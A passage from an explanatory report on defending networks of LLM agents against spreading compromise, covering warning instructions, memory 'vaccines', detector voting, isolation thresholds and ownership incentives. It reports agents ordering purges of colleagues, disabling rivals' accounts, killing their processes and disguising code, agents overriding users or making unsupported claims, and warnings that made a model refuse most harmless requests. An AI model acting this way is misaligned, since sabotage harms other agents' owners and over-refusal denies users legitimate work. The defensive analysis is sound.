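| Average | 77 / 87 | 87 / 52 | 88 / 61 | 83 / 88 | 90 / 88 |

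The instructions raised average robustness by about 11 points but lowered acceptance by 26 to 35 points. The August version of GPT-4o became perfectly robust in these runs but refused five out of six harmless requests. Active vaccines protected about as well as instructions and left acceptance unchanged.

With 36 runs per cell, small differences in robustness could easily be chance, and a score of 100% is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 8%. The loss of cooperation under instructions is much too large to be chance, but part of it may be reasonable caution, because an agent that asked for confirmation before following an odd request would have counted as refusing it.

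The vaccines may also have a drawback that the cooperation test did not detect. In one of the active false memories, an agent receives an order to evacuate the laboratory because of possible contamination, and distrusts it partly because the message is "too short and out of style". A real emergency order could easily be both, and none of the test's harmless requests could show whether vaccinated agents would obey it.

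### Whether newer models still pay this tax

These models all date from 2024 or earlier. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tests newer models on the underlying problem of how much to trust another agent.

In one experiment, an agent had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as choosing a route, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent could detect this only by comparing overlapping reports. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Claude Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

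In the other experiment, agents did worse if they trusted each other too little. Four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own that pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of cases, while groups of other Claude models did so in only 17 to 36%.

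Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so a model can be harder to fool without ignoring a lone dissenter. But Anthropic argues that merely making a given model more sceptical would cause it to be fooled less often and to ignore lone dissenters more often. These experiments added no warnings or vaccines, so it is unknown whether a generic warning still makes a 2026 model refuse harmless requests. An owner should test for this before installing one.

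A narrower warning should be less disruptive. The paragraph that protected agents in *Mind Viruses* was about requests that include instructions to pass them on, which are rarer in ordinary work than requests that merely look odd.

### Too sparse to be reliable, too dense to be safe

Cutting connections also removes chances for agents to correct each other's mistakes. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* combines error correction and contagion in one calculation.

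Suppose each agent answers a question correctly with probability 0.65, asks its neighbours, and goes with the majority. If the answers are independent, an agent needs at least 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time.

Spread sets the maximum. Let τ be how often a compromised agent exposes each neighbour before someone corrects it, and a the probability that an exposed agent takes up the error and passes it on. If every agent has d neighbours, then

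R = a × τ × d

With τ = 0.12 and a = 1/3, R stays below 1 for up to 24 neighbours, so networks with 16 to 24 neighbours per agent are both reliable and safe. With a = 2/3, R is already 1.28 at 16 neighbours, so no network meets both requirements. The owner would then have to lower a below 0.52, for example by making agents check claims before repeating them.

The researchers simulated this with 32 agents and counted an outbreak when an error reached at least seven of them. At a = 1/3, outbreaks occurred in 5% of runs with 16 neighbours and 20% with 30. At a = 2/3, they occurred in 27% and 58%. The upper limit disappears if agents divide a fixed number of messages among their neighbours, because R then no longer depends on d.

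A test with Grok 4.3 adds little to this. As connections per agent rose from two to five, the average number of neighbours that adopted a planted error rose from 0.67 to 1.67, always a third of those exposed. But the prompts stated how reliable each source was, and the model followed those numbers exactly in all 420 decisions. The test therefore confirmed the arithmetic but did not measure how gullible the model is.

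Real agents probably have less room than the calculation suggests, because their answers are not independent. When Anthropic asked 30 agents to build a game, 18 of them named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". Sixteen neighbours that answer alike add less reliability than 16 independent ones would, but they still add exposure.

The effect of separating agents depends on their work. Anthropic had 45 agents with a shared forum look for software vulnerabilities, and compared them with agents working alone. The connected group found 266 and the separate agents found 21, but the connected group used about four times as much computation and searched more of the code. In the parts that both searched, they used about the same amount of computation per vulnerability. An owner could separate agents on such easily divided work while losing little. Separation would disrupt the work more when agents build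 one program together, because they need each other's changes.

### Forged alarms and purges

Attackers can exploit a system that isolates suspects, as the false warning on Microsoft's test network showed. Similarly, some slave-making ants release a chemical before raiding a nest for its pupae. The defenders mistake it for their own alarm signal, panic and scatter.

*Hacking the Colony* (Aswale, López and colleagues, 2022) describes an early simulation of forged signals, using 1,024 ants that mark routes to food with a scent. Some ants were saboteurs that laid the same scent where there was no food. When saboteurs made up 3% of the colony, each honest ant collected an average of 0.14 units of food, compared with 21.74 without saboteurs. Most honest ants ended up circling the nest.

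Aswale and colleagues' defence let honest ants lay a warning scent when they had followed a trail for too long without finding food. Other ants ignored a trail once its warning scent was stronger than its food scent. At the best settings, honest ants collected just over 8 units each, far more than 0.14 but well under half the normal amount. At poor settings, they doubted good trails and collected only 1 to 5 units.

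The saboteurs in this simulation never laid the warning scent. If they had put it on good trails, they might have used the colony's own defence to starve it. The result therefore supports letting members warn each other only when attackers cannot forge the warning.

In *Mind Viruses*, the compromised agents that talked of purging others also ordered it. Papadopoulos et al. quote an agent that had taken up the idea of AI dominance and declared a colleague a "Hostile Artifact". It told others to lock down the code base and treat everything the colleague submitted as an attack. In another run, an agent took a colleague's silence as disobedience and ordered the team to isolate that colleague and ignore or overwrite its messages.

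The agents seldom took seriously harmful actions, but their orders were worded like legitimate quarantine orders. A healthy agent that had learned to cut off suspects when another agent told it to might therefore have obeyed them.

### Conflicts that look like attacks

Agents can also treat each other as attackers when none of them has been compromised. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model, for four hours each time.

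The agents kept undoing each other's work, and each soon mistook this for deliberate obstruction. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed the others' processes, and disguised their own code as a rival's.

Most runs with the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never ended. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in some of these one agent had first won by force and then restored the others' access. Greater ability did not by itself make the agents more restrained, since the Mythos models were often quick to lock out their rivals before agreeing to a truce.

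A monitor would have good reason to stop agents that write malware. But cleaning these agents would achieve nothing, because they carry no payload to remove and their instructions would restart the fight over which language the program should use. To end it, someone has to choose the language.

Ordinary congestion can also look like a deliberate attempt to overload the system on a network monitor. In another of Anthropic's tests, agents that shared a job queue kept requesting a turn, up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests and only 117 accepted jobs. Because copies of a model tend to react to a shortage in the same way, a detector might flag dozens of healthy agents at once.

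### Asking for a second opinion

An owner can reduce false alarms by requiring two detectors to agree. If their errors are independent, both flag 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of healthy agents. In the population of 1,000, that is 0.4 healthy agents instead of 20, and a flagged agent now has a 92% chance of being compromised. But the share of compromised agents caught falls from 95% to 90%.

A second detector need not add much computation, because it only has to examine the 25 agents that the first one flagged. The Grok 4.3 experiment used about 1,000 *tokens* (the word fragments that models read and write) per decision. At that rate, the second detector increases the tokens used in a full check from about 1 million to 1.025 million.

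A majority vote of three detectors catches more compromised agents than a single detector (99%) and wrongly flags fewer healthy ones (about one). This takes roughly twice as many checks as using one detector, because two detectors check every agent and the third checks only the 40 or so on which they disagree. Among the safeguards described earlier, signing added only milliseconds per message, while rehearsed conversations doubled the running time.

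All of this depends on the detectors having different blind spots. Accusers need different blind spots too, so an operator should ask for several accusers that have different owners, run on different models, and have each observed the evidence directly.

Confirmation also takes time. In the earlier example, a compromised agent makes five contacts per cycle and 10% of them succeed, so each cycle of waiting adds 0.5 to R. The owner can avoid this increase by holding the suspect's messages until the second result arrives.

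### Matching the response to the evidence

The isolation rule gives a different threshold for each response because milder responses cost a healthy agent less. The table uses an assumed loss of $500 from leaving a compromised agent connected.

| Response | Cost if the agent is healthy | Use when the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| Hold its messages for ten minutes | $5 | 1% |
| Pause it for an hour | $50 | 9% |
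| Restore an old checkpoint | $500 | 50% |
| Remove it permanently | $4,500 | 90% |

After one alarm, when the probability that the agent is compromised is 19%, the owner should pause the agent but not restore it. After two independent alarms, when the probability is 92%, restoring it is clearly justified. These costs are invented, and the thresholds hold only if each response prevents the whole loss. If holding messages for ten minutes prevents only $100 of the loss, the threshold for holding them rises from 1% to 5%.

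Insects also have responses short of attack. Scharf and colleagues describe two ant species whose workers do not fight strangers from their own population, but differ in how they touch them and share food with them.

Even mild responses become expensive when false alarms are frequent. With 20 false alarms a day, hour-long pauses at $50 each would cost the owner about $1,000 daily. An attacker who can easily trigger alarms could keep pausing the same agent at a critical moment, so the owner needs to limit how often one source can cause a pause.

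Making suspensions expire limits the harm of a false accusation. In the simulated ant colony, when false trails never faded, four saboteurs among 1,024 ants cut food collection to 5% of normal. When the false scent faded five times faster than ordinary scent, it took many more saboteurs to do serious harm. But if suspensions expire, a compromised agent may reconnect before anyone has examined it.

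### Who pays

According to *Sociality and parasite transmission*, animals that all have a chance to reproduce come into conflict over who does the dangerous jobs, unlike sterile ant workers. Meerkats, for example, have to settle who watches for predators.

Suppose several companies' agents share a network, and a compromised agent costs its own company h. Each compromised agent compromises R others on average, and each of those costs some other company h. The network's expected loss is h/(1 − R), but the first company counts only h. If isolating a healthy agent also costs h and R is 0.9, the company will isolate an agent when the probability that it is compromised is above 50%, while the network would be better off if it did so above 9%. Between these thresholds, the company saves money on average by leaving a suspect agent connected, and the other companies bear the risk.

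A platform operator may make the opposite mistake and isolate agents on slight suspicion. If customers blame it for outbreaks but not for lost work, it has little reason to care about C.

Making each side pay for its mistakes would bring the two thresholds closer. Companies would owe damages when their agents pass on a compromise, and the operator would compensate owners whose agents it wrongly isolated. This would require records good enough to settle disputes. Small companies may be unable to pay for a large outbreak, and guaranteed compensation would tempt some owners to provoke false alarms.

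Protection against infection has the same weakness. In the earlier example where 75% of agents must be immune, making 70% immune lowers R from 4 to 1.2. The owners of the remaining agents then face less danger and have less reason to pay for protection, even though outbreaks can still grow.

Experiments on everyday tasks give little reason to expect separately owned agents to solve this by themselves. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four simulated settings where people shared something, such as a computing budget or a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each person had their own agent than when one agent served everybody. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about them.

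The remedies Paliskara and colleagues found were rules that did not depend on improving the agents' intentions. A designated leader and clear priorities helped agents share a budget, and group orders failed less often when agents had to read their messages before placing one. For defence, a leader could assign checks and collect the money for them. But if every agent obeys the leader, an attacker who compromises it can reach them all.

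The operator could instead make protection a condition of joining, as some workplaces require vaccination. This stops owners from relying on everyone else's spending, but it makes joining more expensive for small owners. The requirement works best if the operator specifies a result, such as a maximum rate of successful test attacks, and lets owners choose their tools. If everyone had to install the same detector, a payload that evaded it once would evade it everywhere.
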